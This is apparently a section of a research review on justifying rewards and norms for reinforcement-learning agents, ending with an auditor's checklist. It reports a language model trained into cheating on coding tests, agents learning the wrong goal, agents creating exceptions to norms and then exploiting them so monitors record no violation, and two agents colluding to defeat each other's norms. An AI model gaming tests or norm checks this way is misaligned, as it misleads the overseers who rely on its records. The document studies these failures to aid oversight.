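| The learned policy follows the reasons behind the reward. | tests in new situations where those reasons and other possible goals call for different actions |
| Those reasons caused this action. | a rerun of the policy in this situation with the relevant facts changed, or an intervention on its internal computation |

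Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, giving it 1 point for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching an empty corner. In most of the training mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner required the same moves. After standard training, the mouse headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, unless the cheese had been outside that corner in about 10% of the training mazes.

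The mouse lost very little by learning the wrong goal. If 1% of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere and the most a mouse can score is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct this behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

The experiment did not use an argument graph, but a graph that accepted "the mouse reached the cheese" would have produced the same rewards. Every reward in the log would then have been justified, so an overseer would have had to move the cheese to detect the problem, rather than rely on the log alone.

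Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they trained more on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best achievable score. This prevented the failure when only 1% of the mazes separated the two goals. The most advanced version worked even when only one maze in 100,000 did, but it relied on a program that calculated the best achievable score exactly. With an estimated score, the same method did worse than standard training on a harder task with keys and chests. The remedy also depends on the reward being right in the rare cases, where a graph is most likely to lack an argument.

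The learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. In another version of Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues kept the higher-priority norm, which required the agent to eat a ghost early on, but changed the lower-priority norm to forbid eating any ghost. They trained agents with the same penalties using two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. The PPO agents broke the higher-priority norm in about 4% of games and the DQN agents in about 41%. A justification of the penalties would have applied equally to both groups of agents.

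Earlier training can also affect what an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then gave some of them a second goal. When later offered pairs of objects, these retrained agents still valued features of the first goal that the second stage had not rewarded. Shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour, though the reward required both. If designers change the judges during training, as Chaput did in some of his experiments, the current graph may therefore not fully show what the agent will pursue in new situations.

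The agents' choices were at least predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs of objects left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This suggests an overseer can learn what an agent pursues by testing it, although the mazes were small and the agents had at most two training stages.

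Language models can also learn unwanted habits from examples with the right outcomes. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by cheating. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, kept only the honest solutions, and retrained the model on these with the instruction removed. It then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. In about a third of the honest solutions, the model had written in its reasoning that it intended to pass the tests.

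This was training by imitation, so it is only indirect evidence about rewards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same solutions. But the GPT-4o-mini result shows that checking every outcome is not enough if training also reinforces the reasoning before each outcome.

Even a policy that usually follows the right reasons may act on something else in a particular case. The overseer can test this by changing the recorded state and rerunning the policy. Suppose a taxi drives past a customer near a car park, and still does so after the overseer removes the car park from the state. Something else, such as a lorry close behind, may also be enough on its own to make the taxi drive past, so the overseer should also remove both together.

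*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "justification" more strictly than most of the work described here. It requires a justification for breaking a norm to be grounded in some aspect of the process that led to the decision. By that standard, a graph used only to set the agent's rewards does not justify the agent's action until someone shows that the agent acted for the reasons in the graph.

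### Norm avoidance

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a norm without a recorded violation, which Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. A human example from Alcaraz's thesis is the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which people attributed partly to a wish to get around the restrictions on going outside.

Another of his examples is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, falls behind, and then speeds. Alcaraz computes the violation score as

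V = min(0, C − D).

C is 0 if the agent does what the norm requires and −1 if it does not. D is 0 if the norm is in force and −1 if an exception has defeated it. A punctual tram that speeds has C = −1 and D = 0, so V is −1. For a late tram that speeds, both are −1, so V is 0, whether a storm delayed the tram or the tram caused its own delay.

Under Alcaraz's definition, a step is norm avoidant if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does what the norm would have forbidden, and at least one of these conditions does not hold:

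- Something external defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant path to one of its goals.
- The norm was defeated on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left it in force.

The definition's wording is too strict. Suppose a car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked, and a fallen tree blocks the only road to its destination. The car meets the condition about external causes but not the other condition, so using the pavement is wrong under the definition, even though Alcaraz's own tests count it as correct. His explanation of the definition is more useful. An agent should not create an exception and then exploit it, unless it had a legitimate goal that it could not reach otherwise, and it should comply whenever it still can.

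To apply this idea, the agent has to know when it is responsible for an exception. It also learns to estimate how likely each action is to defeat the norm, and it is responsible if another available action would have made this less likely. For example, if the tram has a 10% chance of running late when it leaves on time and a 90% chance when it waits, waiting makes it responsible for the delay. Any difference counts, however small, so an error in the estimates could lead the agent to assign responsibility wrongly.

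Alcaraz proposes three remedies. Like π-NoCCHIO, each compares actions by several estimates in a fixed order:

- Lex first avoids violations, then avoids exploiting exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then seeks task reward.
- Lex-C adds two steps before task reward. It reaches as many goals as possible, and then complies as far as possible even with norms that something external has defeated.
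- Lex-O follows the same order as Lex-C, but lets the agent use an exception that it created while properly pursuing another goal.

He compared them with an agent that considers only reward, using six small test cases. The table shows which agents behaved correctly.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only road is blocked | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
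| The road is blocked, but there is a longer route | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| A building may buy from the national network only if it has drawn less than it needs from the local supply | do not draw less just to be allowed to buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same building draws less because it shares energy with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram could wait for more passengers and then speed | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
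| The same, but serving a busy stop is a separate goal | wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | no | yes | yes | yes |

Of the six cases, the reward-only agent got one right, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. The reward-only agent broke the norm in three of its five failures and relied on an exception it did not need in the other two.

The results show that the remedies work as intended in simple situations. Each case has only a few states and no randomness, and Alcaraz designed the cases and decided which behaviour was correct. He accepts that someone might disagree with his judgement about the building that shares energy and then buys more. If they are right, Lex-C gets every case right and Lex-O does not.

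The two tram cases also show how much the verdict depends on the designer's list of goals. Waiting for passengers is wrong in the first case and right in the second because only the second includes serving them as a goal. A careless or self-interested designer could make many kinds of avoidance acceptable by adding goals.

Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method guarantees the absence of norm avoidance. He also warns that two agents could cooperate by defeating each other's norms, so that neither would be responsible for the exception it used.

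Ordinary monitoring may miss the problem. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a monitor that penalizes direct violations but waives the penalty for justified exceptions, such as a driverless taxi speeding because its passenger has a medical emergency. Such a monitor would also have to check who caused the circumstances that justify the exception, or it might excuse a violation by the tram that made itself late.

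Recording the use of exceptions as well as violations can reveal differences between agents that violation counts alone would miss. In one of the Pac-Man tests, agents were allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Agents trained with DQN and PPO both committed very few violations, 0.05 and 0.02 per game respectively. But the DQN agents ate blue ghosts 1.9 times per game, and the PPO agents only 0.7 times. Neufeld and colleagues think the PPO agents had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

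### Persuasion, values and scale

Critics can object that people may choose arguments to persuade. A taxi company could build a graph only from true arguments that favour its taxis, and the calculation would still be correct. The usual reply is that opponents can attack the arguments openly, and in the sepsis study, training against an opponent did make debaters much harder to mislead. But this protection depends on who takes part and what they can see, because an accusation stands if nobody answers it, as in Dung's example of the two warring countries. A resident who can't see her neighbours' consumption can't show that a comparison with them is wrong, and cyclists can't object if they aren't invited to take part.

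A graph also encodes its author's values. If a car park within 40 metres defeats the taxi exception, someone has decided that traffic flow matters more than sparing a customer a 40-metre walk. Defenders reply that a critic can point to the 40-metre condition and propose another without rewriting the rest of the graph. This is an advantage over a reward learned as one opaque score, but it covers only the values that appear in the graph. If no argument mentions customers who use wheelchairs, those customers have no condition to dispute. Penalties and priority numbers such as b also express values, and they lie outside the graph.

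One objection to formal argumentation is that people can't write every argument by hand for a complex task. Programs can learn graphs from data, and language models can generate arguments, but both introduce new errors. The version of ARIA that also learns supports averaged 70.7% accuracy on the heart disease data, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points between runs. Alcaraz mainly blames overfitting, because accuracy on new cases fell as the search continued. ARIA also divides each continuous measurement into six ranges, so a learned reason may depend on a boundary that no doctor would choose. And if the data come from groups that disagree about a norm, ARIA may merge their views into a graph that neither group would accept.

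Learned and generated graphs therefore replace some of the work of writing arguments with the work of checking them. This may still be worthwhile, since judging a proposed reason is often easier than thinking of one. But a person can check only a limited number of arguments, so a graph too large to write by hand may also be too large to review.

### What should an auditor check?

An auditor should start with the inputs to the graph and move on to the agent's behaviour, because tests of whether a policy follows its reasons are of little use if the reasons are wrong. She can proceed in this order:

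1. Recompute the verdict and the reward from the recorded facts, using the version of the graph, the semantics and the scoring rule that were in force. If the results differ from the record, either the record is incomplete or the program is faulty.
2. Check the facts against an independent source, beginning with those that would reverse the verdict if they were false.
3. Ask the people affected, and an opponent with access to the same data, which arguments are missing. Add them and recompute.
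4. Question the attacks and weights on which the verdict depends, and run the graph under other reasonable semantics. If the verdict changes, ask who made the choice and why.
5. Work out which behaviour would earn the most reward over a whole run, including stalling and doing nothing.
6. Test the policy in situations where the stated reasons and simpler goals call for different actions. Include goals from earlier stages of training.
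7. List the exceptions that the agent used. For each one, find out who or what brought it about and whether the agent could have reached its goal by complying.
8. For a disputed action, restore the recorded state, change the decisive facts separately and together, and rerun the policy. If nobody saved the state or the version of the policy that acted, the auditor may still be able to say whether the action was acceptable, but not why the agent took it.
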